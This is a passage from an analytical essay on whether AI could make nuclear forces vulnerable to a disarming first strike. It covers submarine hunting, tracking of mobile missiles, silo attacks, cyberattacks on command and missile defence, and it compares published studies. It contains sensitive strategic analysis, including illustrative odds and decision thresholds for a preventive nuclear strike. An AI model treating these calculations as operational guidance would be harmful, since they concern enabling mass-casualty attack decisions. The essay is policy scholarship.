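All these responses would appear in the historical record as restraint, because nobody attacked. But some of them can make nuclear war more likely even if no leader decides to start one.

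Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear launch is 0.1% a year, and an exposed state's precautions raise it to 0.5%. Over 30 years, the total risk rises from about 3% to about 14%. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show how a policy that prevents deliberate attacks could still add a lot of danger.

Launch on warning gives leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm. Dispersal takes nuclear weapons out of well-guarded bases, and letting local commanders order a launch weakens central control.

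Dispersal can also alarm the other side. Long and Green worry that American sensors would detect an enemy preparing or moving its weapons in a crisis, and that some officials would see this as an opportunity. The movement might look like preparation for an attack, and it might also mean that the launchers would soon be much harder to find. In terms of the earlier rule, r (the chance of an enemy attack) would seem to be rising just as p was about to fall, so officials could argue for striking immediately.

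Building more weapons carries less risk of a sudden accident, but it takes years and can provoke the other side to build more. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a report for the Stimson Center, describe this happening in the United States. In 2023 a congressional commission called for a larger or different American nuclear force, or both, to deal with Russia and China together. If China is building because it fears American counterforce, such a change would give it another reason to continue.

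### Using an advantage to make threats

A state with a nuclear advantage can threaten its rival instead of attacking. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in a 2018 book that such threats can work because the country that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks in a crisis, so its opponent is more likely to back down. Preble and Ruiz reject this argument. They think a state needs only enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage, and that extra weapons give it no useful power over other countries.

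Kroenig counts the Soviet nuclear threats of 1969 as a success, because China agreed to negotiate after months of refusing. Gerson agrees that the threats led China to negotiate. Preble and Ruiz reply that China conceded nothing of substance in the talks, and that the border dispute outlasted the Soviet Union. The threats achieved little beyond bringing China to talks, and they also led China to put its nuclear weapons on alert, which was probably a stronger reaction than Moscow had intended.

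The Cuban missile crisis is harder for Kroenig to explain. The United States had a far larger arsenal, but Kennedy told his advisers that the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey in return for the Soviets withdrawing theirs from Cuba. Kroenig quotes Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, who believed American nuclear superiority had made the Soviets back off, but Dillon did not know about the Turkey deal. Six other officials said in 1982 that superiority had not driven their decisions, and Kroenig discounts their account as partly political. The recordings made during the crisis are better evidence than later memories, and they support Preble and Ruiz's view.

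Preble and Ruiz also cite a count by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in which countries with nuclear weapons succeeded in 16% of their attempts to coerce opponents without them, compared with 33% for countries that had no nuclear weapons. This does not prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, since nuclear powers may make more ambitious demands, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an overwhelming nuclear advantage usually makes opponents give in. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 even though their leaders suspected that it had nuclear weapons.

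Still, Preble and Ruiz go further than their evidence allows. They criticise Kroenig for drawing general laws from a few unique crises, then use the same crises to conclude that superiority can frighten opponents but cannot compel them. Their argument also depends on the weaker side keeping a force that can retaliate, which AI might take away. Kennedy thought that more American missiles made little difference because some Soviet missiles would get through, but he might have reasoned differently if none would.

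The 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis comes closest to that situation among the crises between nuclear powers that they examine. China could barely retaliate with nuclear weapons and still gave up very little, but it had an enormous army next to the Soviet Union. A state without such an army might have to concede more. The demand would also matter, because few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over an uninhabited island, but they might believe one over an AI project that the stronger state saw as a danger to its survival.

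### Advances that a rival cannot see

Threatening a rival also warns it that it is vulnerable, which was the point of the Soviet campaign in 1969. But a government that has secretly found another country's submarines may lose track of them if it uses the discovery as a threat. The other country could change its patrol routes, stop using its radios or keep its boats in port under heavy protection.

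The risk of losing the advantage depends partly on where it came from. New sensors are hard to conceal for long, because other countries can watch satellites enter orbit and ships tow microphones through the sea. The public learned in 2009 about the RQ-170, a stealthy American drone that Long and Green think could follow mobile missiles in countries with weak air defences, and one crashed in Iran two years later. An exposed state that sees such equipment arriving has some time to adapt, as the Soviet Union did when it moved its submarines closer to home.

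A country can get better at finding hidden forces by improving its analysis, and its rivals may see no sign of the change. During the Iraq war, American intelligence developed a system called Real Time Regional Gateway, which combined signals from ground antennas, aircraft and satellites to locate insurgents from their phone calls. Much of the improvement came from combining the data faster, so someone watching only the aircraft and satellites might not have known that anything had changed.

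AI could make such hidden advances larger. Long and Green stress that analysts must watch mobile missiles for a long time before they understand where the launchers go. But an intelligence agency may already have years of stored images and radio intercepts. If a new AI system found patterns in them that human analysts had missed, the agency might learn in days what would otherwise take years of fresh observation, and the exposed state would have had no reason to change its habits.

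A secret advance would be less dangerous than an obvious one in one respect, because a government that does not know its forces are exposed has no new reason to put its missiles on alert or give local commanders authority to fire. The greater danger would come from the stronger state, which would have a motive for preventive attack because it would know that its rival was unprepared and that the opportunity might not last.

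Such opportunities can disappear without warning. According to one account that Long and Green cite, American intelligence found a weakness that would have let the United States stop Soviet commanders from sending orders to their nuclear forces, but the Soviets later fixed it. A president might take such an episode as a reason to act quickly, or not to trust a secret advantage at all.

Secrecy also makes it hard to reassure a rival that no breakthrough has occurred. The United States could show China that it had not launched a new group of radar satellites, but it could not easily show what its AI systems had learned from old data. Chinese leaders might assume the worst and keep their forces on higher alert for years. They could also take precautions without knowing what the Americans had found, such as randomizing patrols or building more silos.

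In the past, exposed states often found out about the danger before anyone attacked. The Soviet Union learned of it from spies in the US Navy, and China from the CIA director's remarks to reporters. Some of the apparent restraint in the record may have resulted from timely warnings that gave the weaker side a chance to protect itself. To get the same warning about a breakthrough in analysis, a state might need a spy among the few people who had seen the results.

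## What AI adds to the search for submarines

The US Navy could follow Soviet missile submarines in the 1970s partly because they were noisy, and today's boats are far quieter. If AI made them as easy to follow as the old ones, a leader might expect to destroy a rival's submarines along with the rest of its arsenal, which no past leader could expect. The most careful published studies find that AI will help the searchers, but not nearly that much. Their forecasts are less certain to hold if AI also makes research on new sensors much faster.

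### Why submarines are hard to find

Searchers mostly listen for submarines with passive sonar, which makes no noise but works only if the submarine is loud enough to stand out from waves, ships and whales. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that the range of passive sonar seems to be shrinking for all submarines, even though the equipment has improved.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can find a silent boat. But the boat can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives the boat time to leave.

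Submarines also leave a wake and distort the Earth's magnetic field. The magnetic effect is detectable only from nearby, and a submarine can reduce some of its other effects by moving slowly at depth. Satellite radar can sometimes pick up changes at the surface, but Stefanick finds no public evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for a deep, slow submarine.

When a sensor picks something up, software has to classify it as a submarine or something else. Suppose a search system classifies a million signals an hour and wrongly reports a submarine only once in 100,000. It will raise 240 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps ten real boats. Making the software less sensitive would cut the false alarms, but it would also miss faint boats. Software can't recover information that never reached the microphone, but AI can ease this trade-off by learning what whales and cargo ships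 sound like. If it cut false alarms to 24 a day, patrol aircraft might be able to check them all.

### Finding, following and destroying

Suppose that searchers can cover a patrol area once every ten days, and that their sensors never miss a boat within range. They would be certain to find a stationary boat within ten days. A moving boat might wander into water they had already checked. In the standard model of random search, the chance of having found it after t days is

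1 − e^(−t/10)

This gives 63% after ten days, 95% after 30 and 99% after 46, but never 100%. If AI doubled the sensors' detection range, the searchers would cover the area twice as fast and reach 99% in 23 days. That is a big improvement, but in that time a submarine might finish its patrol and another might take its place.

Once the searchers find a submarine, they have to follow it or they will soon lose it. Even at 5 knots, it covers about 220 kilometres in a day, so after a day it could be anywhere in an area larger than England. They have to keep something quiet close to it for weeks. The US Navy uses attack submarines for this, but Stefanick counts only 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. In a war, the navy would also need them to sink ships and protect supplies.

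A disarming strike must destroy every boat at about the same moment. If the attacker had an accurate track on each of ten boats 95% of the time, and the tracks failed independently, it would have all ten only about 60% of the time. These odds matter less for a preventive attack than for a preemptive one, because a government that fears no imminent attack can wait until all the tracks look good. Its best chance would come in a quiet period, when few boats were at sea. Kaysen's 1961 plan was also most likely to work in a quiet period. The attacker would still need to know that every track was right, and one might be of a decoy or the wrong submarine.

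### Sanchez's survey of new sensors

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the technologies most often expected to expose submarines. He concludes that only one of them, AI applied to passive sonar, can improve detection, and that the improvement will be gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

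Sanchez worked out what limits each kind of sensor and then made order-of-magnitude estimates, which are meant to be right to within about a factor of ten. Such estimates are enough for many of these questions, because small errors won't change the answer if a sensor falls short by a factor of 1,000. He explained his reasons in an earlier seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*.

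| Technology | Sanchez's assessment |
|---|---|
| Quantum sensors | Do not address what limits detection now |
| Advanced acoustic sensors | Do not address what limits detection now |
| Sensors on satellites | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible |
| Laser detection (LiDAR) | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible |
| AI applied to passive sonar | Helps, but gradually |

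Quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields extremely precisely, but that precision may not help find submarines. A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so at ten times the distance it is 1,000 times weaker. A quantum sensor might be able to measure something that faint, but it would also measure natural variations in the Earth's magnetic field more precisely. If those variations are larger than the submarine's disturbance, the searcher still has trouble telling the two apart.

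AI addresses the main difficulty with passive sonar, which is separating a faint sound from the background. Sanchez calls the gains "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary", based on AI's results in unclassified research. Relying on that research is a real weakness, since navies keep their best recordings and software secret. Long and Green found that most outside experts had badly underestimated American tracking during the Cold War, and outside experts could be making the same mistake now.

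The finding also applies only to submarine forces that can survive today, to which Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat. It is reassuring about American submarines, but less so about any boats that the US Navy can already find.

### Whose submarines have room to hide

American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, and they mostly travel without escorts. Stefanick thinks hunting them would cost an enormous amount and might achieve very little, because even finding one is impractical.

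Russian and Chinese submarines have generally been easier to hear, and they leave from ports close to American allies. Both countries therefore rely less on stealth than on making the search dangerous. They keep their submarines in bastions near home, where aircraft, warships and mines can threaten anyone who comes looking. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China is thought to use mainly the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea.

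China has the worse geography. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* describes its home waters as shallow, confined and patrolled by the United States, Japan and South Korea. The German broadcaster DW reports that foreign sensors can easily locate Chinese submarines as they leave their bases on Hainan Island. But locating a submarine near its base is much easier than knowing where it is three weeks later. Stefanick cites a retired American naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them at the start of a crisis.

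Newer Chinese boats are probably quieter, but the public evidence is poor. The US Navy's published comparison dates from 2009, and Chinese sources from the same decade rate their boats more favourably. Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones.

Stefanick expects all three countries to keep some submarines safe for at least the next 20 years. He argues that new sensors and underwater drones will protect a country's own submarines before they threaten an enemy's, because equipment is far easier to install and repair near one's own coast. For example, a Chinese microphone off Hainan can warn a Chinese submarine that an American one is following it.

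This argument is convincing for rivals with similar technology. But Stefanick assumes that the United States and its allies will improve at about the same pace as Russia and China. Pimpale worries that AI will put one country far ahead. If so, the weaker country's sensors might not detect the stronger country's newest drones, even close to home.

Bruce Jones and David Victor, who wrote the September 2026 report for Brookings, emphasise communication. On land, AI can connect sensors and weapons into a "kill web", in which any sensor can direct any weapon. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that physics sharply limits such webs underwater, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater. Sound travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a message would take about 17 minutes to cross 1,500 kilometres of ocean, if it could travel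 that far. By then, a boat moving at 5 knots would have moved more than 2 kilometres. Sound also carries far less data than radio.

Drones could surface to use radio, but they would then be easier to spot. They also need a lot of energy to cross an ocean. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the United States has no major operational programme for large underwater drones, though Jones added that this could change quickly. Jones and Stefanick belong to the same research centre at Brookings, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected experts.

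### The case for transparent seas

David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, expects much faster change. He thinks that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent as radar made the skies in the twentieth century. Satellites would look for ripples and temperature changes, and fibre-optic cables on the seabed would act as microphones. Hundreds of uncrewed vessels would investigate anything suspicious, and AI would combine the results and predict where a submarine was likely to go next.

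The best part of this argument is about combining sensors. Sanchez mostly assesses them one at a time, which could miss the benefit. If three independent sensors each raise a false alarm in 1% of cases, all three will do so together in only one case in a million. But if each detects a real submarine only 30% of the time, all three will detect it together less than 3% of the time. AI can do better by weighing faint evidence from each sensor without requiring them all to agree. It would gain less if one storm could confuse all three at once.

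Stupples's main practical example is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship that has followed a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help. This is good evidence that machines can do some of the work of following a submarine, but it does not show that they can find a quiet nuclear-powered one in the open ocean. Stupples calls the whole vision "technically ambitious" and expects navies to respond with decoys and quieter engines.

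The 2030s also look early for a network this large. O'Connor reports that Orca, a large underwater drone Boeing is building for the US Navy, is about five years late. Manta Ray, a glider-like drone from the Pentagon's research agency, may need another decade to be ready for use. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that growing fleets of such drones would make the seabed more transparent over time, but she gave no date.

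China is trying to build such a network. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer system, from the seabed to space, meant to make submarines visible across the western Pacific. Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025.

Some Chinese claims go further. According to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*, scientists at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute developed an AI system that combines sonar, radar and measurements of water temperature and salinity. They reported that a submarine would have only a 5% chance of escaping.

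Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, doubt that China can do this yet. According to Asia Times, they argue that it would take many connected layers of sensors and probably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. They found no proof that China had developed and tested all the necessary equipment. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* adds that publications sympathetic to Beijing regularly promote unverified advances. China also has an obvious reason to exaggerate, because the claim might scare foreign submarines away from its coast. CSIS's *Building Undersea Power* reports that most scholars consider the Chinese navy far behind Western ones in undersea warfare, though it has begun to fix its weaknesses.

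Even if the 5% figure were accurate, it would not give China a disarming strike. With ten boats in range, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one escaped. More importantly, American missile submarines can stay in the open ocean, far outside the network. The American attack submarines that hunt Chinese ones would be most at risk. If the network drove them away, China's second-strike force would be safer, as Stefanick predicts.

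### If AI speeds up the research

AI could also help searchers indirectly, by inventing better sensors. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing technology would be 50 years ahead of the level planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

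Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. They describe wide disagreement about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by making flawed theories more useful, so researchers keep them longer. Pruet and colleagues think the evidence for a substantial speed-up is getting stronger.

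Sanchez's forecast covers "the coming decades", but at ten times the usual speed, 30 years of progress would take three. Whether his conclusion would still hold depends on why he dismissed each technology.

Sanchez's case against quantum sensors would hold up fairly well. Faster research could produce a better magnetometer, but it would not remove the natural variations in the Earth's field. His objection to satellites and lasers depends more on the pace of research, because he says the necessary advances seem implausible in the foreseeable future. Even with those advances, seawater would limit how deep a laser could reach. Suppose seawater absorbs 90% of a laser's light every 50 metres. The light has to go down and come back, so each extra 50 metres of depth makes the reflection 100 times weaker. A laser system a million times better would then reach only 150 metres deeper.

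The finding about AI and sonar could go out of date sooner, because it depends on what published systems had already achieved. A faster pace would also make it more likely that somebody invents a sensor nobody expects today. Pruet and colleagues point out that many important breakthroughs, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, came as a surprise. They also mention work using AI to find superconductors that operate at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. In February 2026 they knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

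*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, an Australian National University project described by Williams (2020), allowed for such surprises by considering broad areas of science up to the 2050s instead of the most fashionable devices. Its report, *Transparent Oceans? The Coming SSBN Counter-Detection Task May Be Insuperable*, warns that submarines may eventually be unable to stay hidden. Considering broad areas of science is better suited to a world of very fast research, but it gives much less reason to expect any particular sensor to work.

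Even very fast research would not immediately produce a working network. Suppose a new system would normally need ten years of research and another ten of construction and testing at sea. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 11. Cutting the total to two years would require AI to transform manufacturing too, as Pimpale expects it to.

Faster research would also help the side hiding submarines, but perhaps less quickly. A navy can install new software on its existing sensors within weeks, while a submarine stays in service for decades. Owners of older boats could add decoys or change where they patrol, but they could not easily fit quieter engines. This difference in speed is a good reason not to rely too heavily on Stefanick's expectation that protection will improve faster than the threat.

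Sanchez's forecast is a good guide if sensor research continues at roughly its past pace. If research becomes ten times faster, his physical arguments will still be useful, but his timescale won't be.

### Which states could come closest

China's submarines seem the most likely to become exposed, and the United States would be the country searching for them. The US Navy has long experience of tracking submarines and has allies near the Chinese bases, and China has few boats to find. Asia Times reports that China already keeps missile submarines on continuous patrol, and notes that when only one is at sea, losing it could mean losing all of China's nuclear weapons at sea. Following that boat would be dangerous even without an attack, because its commanders might feel pressure to fire its missiles before they lost them.

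Russia would be a harder target. Stefanick lists 11 Russian missile submarines in 2023, divided between the Arctic and the Pacific, and the newer ones are very quiet. An American search would have to succeed in two distant, defended regions at the same time.

Britain and France normally each keep as few as one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker would have few boats to follow. But each boat is quiet and has an ocean to hide in. Russia would also have to expect American retaliation after an attack on either country. The United States has the safest submarines, and no published evidence suggests that China or Russia is close to finding them.

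None of these studies gives a probability that an American attack would destroy every Chinese submarine at sea. A president would probably rely on the navy's secret record of following them. Suppose the navy had followed 20 patrols in a row without losing track of a boat. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 4.5% for the chance of losing the next one, but at 95% confidence the true figure could be as high as 14%. The navy would need 299 patrols without a failure to bring that upper limit below 1%. If China kept one boat at sea and each patrol lasted ten weeks, this would take more than 57 years, and China would have replaced its submarines long before then.

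In a crisis, China might also send several boats to sea at once. Even if it didn't, a cautious president who assumed a 14% chance of failure, with L at 100 and C at 5, would strike only if an enemy attack seemed at least 19% likely. This calculation doesn't include China's land-based missiles.

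## What AI adds to the search for mobile missiles, and what a whole disarming strike would need

Even if the US Navy could sink every Chinese submarine at sea, China could still retaliate from land. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, which are far easier to see than submarines but can hide among huge numbers of ordinary vehicles. A disarming strike would have to destroy these launchers, the silos and the submarines before any of them could fire.

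### Finding one truck among a million

In peacetime the launchers mostly sit in garrisons, which satellites can photograph, so the search begins when they leave. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could, after ten minutes, be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where a satellite last detected it, an area of about 80 square kilometres. After an hour the area is 36 times as large. Searchers can narrow it by mapping the roads a heavy truck can use, but they still have to look often.

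Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that these conditions occur together only about 30% of the time over land. They also checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once in less than 1% of the hours. Radar works at night and through cloud, so continuous tracking depends on it.

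In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a network of 21 large radar satellites. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast-moving vehicles 40 to 67% of the time. Imaging any given place 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each extra one. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 to $10 million each. But each covers only about a hundredth as much ground as the large design, so matching one large satellite would cost $500 million to $1 billion, which is not much of a saving before adjusting for inflation. The small satellites' main advantage is that an enemy would have to destroy a great many of them to open a gap in coverage.

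Searchers also have to tell launchers from other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software that mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher.

AI can greatly reduce this problem by tracking where each vehicle came from. If searchers watched the missile bases continuously and followed only the 1,000 vehicles that left them each week, software with the same error rate would raise a false alarm about once every ten weeks.

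Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, expects the biggest gains to come from combining many kinds of data. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, published by FPRI, he argues that no single sensor will be enough, but that AI could combine satellite images with drone video, phone tracking, hacked computers and reports from agents. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken 2026) goes further and says the ability to track and destroy moving targets already exists. The article compares this ability to car insurers' phone apps, which can learn a customer's habits well enough to tell when a teenager is driving. But missile crews have strong reason to leave their phones behind, unlike customers who installed the app to get a discount.

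### How launchers disappear again

Following a launcher from its base works only until the searchers lose it. If they have a 99% chance of keeping track of a launcher each hour, they have a 79% chance of still tracking it after a day and 48% after three days. With 100 launchers on the move, they would lose about 21 on the first day. If a launcher enters a tunnel with ten trucks and eleven similar vehicles come out, the software has to identify the launcher again.

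Disguise makes mobile missiles harder to find. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. They also expect generative AI to help hiders by producing convincing false radio traffic, with hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for every real one.

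Researchers have made image-recognition software misidentify objects by changing pictures in ways that people cannot see, and a change that fools one program often fools others. A state could therefore test such changes on its own software without a copy of its rival's. Most of these experiments altered digital images, though, and fooling radar and cameras from several angles at once would be harder.

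A US Air Force experiment reported in 2021 suggests another danger, that the software could be overconfident. The Air Force had trained a program to find a single missile viewed at a slant, then tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the 25% is a poor guide to current systems. The overconfidence is more worrying, because software would also encounter things in a war that it had not seen before.

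A threatened state could also jam radar satellites or shoot them down. Chinese and Russian analysts have described plans to weaken American tracking of mobile targets in this way. Such attacks would be useful once a war had started, but not against a surprise attack outside a crisis, because nobody would have ordered them yet.

### Why the published models disagree

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are the best-known proponents of the view that nuclear forces are getting harder to hide. Their 2017 study, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, used mapping software and unclassified models of attacks. They concluded that better sensors were eroding the safety that mobility once provided, although they accepted that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

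Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, is much less worried. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated radar satellites following launchers, then modelled attacks on a strong and a weaker adversary. Tracking took at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that other studies implicitly assume states will operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in routine would keep the missiles safe.

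An earlier study of China's DF-31 missile, Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), fell between these positions. Li doubted that a planned American radar network could follow the launchers persistently, but warned that the missiles might not survive anyway because the American arsenal was so large.

Much of this disagreement is about how crews behave. MacDonald shows that launchers can survive if their owners take sensible precautions, but not that they would survive an attack tomorrow. A 2020 model by the Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang takes account of China's likely practice. It assumes that in a crisis China would send its launchers to underground sites away from their garrisons, which would give American intelligence several chances to detect them. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* used the model to estimate what would survive an American first strike now and in 2035.

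| Part of China's force | Expected to survive |
|---|---|
| Silo missiles, 2025 | None |
| Silo missiles, 2035 | No more than two or three |
| Mobile launchers in peacetime | Very few |
| Mobile launchers on high alert, 2030s | At most 22, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

Bad as these results are for China, they would give an attacker little reassurance, because the launchers on high alert could still destroy more than 20 American cities. The silo results also assume that China does not launch on warning. CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites and thought the system immature. The US Defense Department's December 2025 assessment was more favourable to China, and if it is right, China could launch many of its silo-based missiles before the American warheads arrived.

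AI would help an attacker most during a crisis, after the launchers have scattered. It adds little to a surprise attack on launchers in peacetime, because an attacker does not need AI to find a launcher parked in its garrison. In a crisis, the attacker is also more likely to fear being struck first.

### Launcher hunts in real wars

The hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 is the usual evidence that mobile launchers are hard to destroy. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019) recounts that American and allied aircraft made about 1,500 strikes against the launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more. The official American survey after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any launchers. Most of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles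 that looked like launchers to their sensors. Iraq was still firing Scuds in the last week of the war.

Israel appears to have done much better against Iran in June 2025. It claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. After 1991, such claims deserve some suspicion, but Iran's rate of fire did fall. According to CSIS, the first two waves contained 150 ballistic missiles and later ones only tens. Israel also attacked missile storage sites, and Iran may have been saving missiles, so the drop does not confirm the number of launchers destroyed.

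CSIS attributes Israel's success to years of intelligence work, infiltration of Iran's military and attack drones smuggled into the country in advance. Its account does not mention AI. The American military has used AI for related work, including Project Maven, which searched drone video for targets in Iraq and Syria. It has also funded research on spotting signs that North Korea was preparing to launch a nuclear missile. None of this shows how much AI would add to a hunt like Israel's.

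Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 shows how much damage a well-prepared attack can do to aircraft on the ground. Ukraine's security service spent 18 months planning the operation and launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia. CSIS reports that the drones hit about 40 aircraft, and that experts think the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's usable strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but its silos and submarines were untouched, so it had no reason to fear that it was being disarmed.

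Wars with conventional weapons are an imperfect guide to a disarming strike, because they give the attacker time to learn and a nuclear first strike would not. In 1991 the American Patriot system at first struggled to intercept Scuds because they broke up in flight, and engineers made 11 changes to its software before it could cope.

Launchers in a conventional war also give away their positions when they fire. An air force can destroy a launcher after its first missile and count that as a success. A disarming strike has to destroy launchers before they fire, so finding one this way is too late. If all 150 missiles in Iran's first two waves had carried nuclear warheads, the later decline in Iran's rate of fire would have helped Israel little.

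In other ways, these wars may make the task look harder than it is. Long and Green argued that the Scud hunt was a poor comparison because the United States had invested far more in tracking Soviet nuclear forces than Iraqi missiles. A nuclear weapon also does not need to land as close to a launcher as a conventional bomb does. The two recent campaigns suggest that launchers and bombers are most vulnerable at the start of a war, when they are close to where the enemy expects them to be. They are much weaker evidence about launchers that have been hiding for a week in a country the size of China.

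### Everything at once

A disarming strike needs all of the following to work within the same short period.

| Task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Destroy the silos | There are hundreds, and some may empty before the attack arrives |
| Destroy the submarines | The attacker has to find and follow every boat at sea |
| Destroy the mobile launchers | They move while the attacking missiles are in flight |
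| Disrupt command | The victim may have arranged for retaliation without orders |
| Prevent launch on warning | The whole attack has to arrive faster than the victim can decide |
| Intercept what survives | Defences may face decoys or a mass launch |

Silos have become much easier to destroy. According to the Belfer Center, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. Against China's 320 or so silos, one such warhead per silo would leave about 32 intact, and two per silo would leave about three. Even three per silo would leave a 27% chance that at least one survived. That attack would take 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed, and CSIS assumes that half of the deployed warheads would have to stay in reserve against Russia.

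Destroying mobile launchers could take even more warheads. Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher can drive a long way in that time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that covering everywhere it might have gone would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or leave them. Attacking 50 scattered launchers with 36 warheads each would use 1,800, the entire deployed American force.

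The attacker could avoid this by sending new directions to its missiles in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert a warhead. Perfect tracking by AI would therefore be of limited use without a new generation of weapons.

A disarming strike would also have to land before the victim could retaliate. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, suggests that weapons launched from nearby or from orbit could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order retaliation. But these weapons would have to reach every silo that quickly. If part of the attack took 25 minutes, the first explosions would give the remaining crews about 15 minutes' warning. The victim could also respond faster by automating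 or delegating the decision to retaliate, though this would raise the risk of accidental war.

A cyberattack on the victim's communications might give the attacker more time. Russia disabled many of Ukraine's satellite modems at the start of its 2022 invasion, but none of the more than 100 later attacks on satellite systems in that war was as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran infer that such attacks may work only once, when the victim does not expect them. Once would be enough for a disarming strike, but the attacker could not test the method beforehand without revealing it. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that any leader would start a nuclear war because this method was available, but they think a leader who had already decided to attack might use it to improve the odds of success.

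Cheap satellites also help the victim, because orders and warnings sent through thousands of small satellites are much harder to cut off than those sent through a few large ones.

### Why missile defence matters so much

Missile defence differs from the other tasks because it can make up for their failures. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying all the silos in time, and the same chance for the submarines and for the launchers, its chance of complete success is 73%, assuming the three are independent. A defence that could stop everything that survives in 90% of the remaining cases would raise the chance of avoiding retaliation to 97%.

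Under the earlier rule for striking first, with L at 100 and C at 5, a leader with a 73% chance of success would strike only if an enemy attack seemed at least 32% likely. With a 97% chance of success, the threshold falls to 8%.

However, a missile defence is most likely to fail when it faces the most missiles. If it could stop a few missiles from submarines or trucks but not hundreds from silos, the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation would be about 88%.

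Current defences fall far short of this. According to Pimpale's longer article, the United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory, each with a 55% chance of success. If they faced the 30 warheads in the CSIS estimate, about ten warheads would get through. With 300 interceptors of the same quality, or ten for each warhead, the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 99%. That figure assumes that the interceptors fail independently, but a good decoy could fool all ten assigned to a warhead.

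Russia and China are also developing glide vehicles, which fly at altitudes of 40 to 50 kilometres. The main American interceptors cannot hit them there, because they cannot reach targets below about 100 kilometres.

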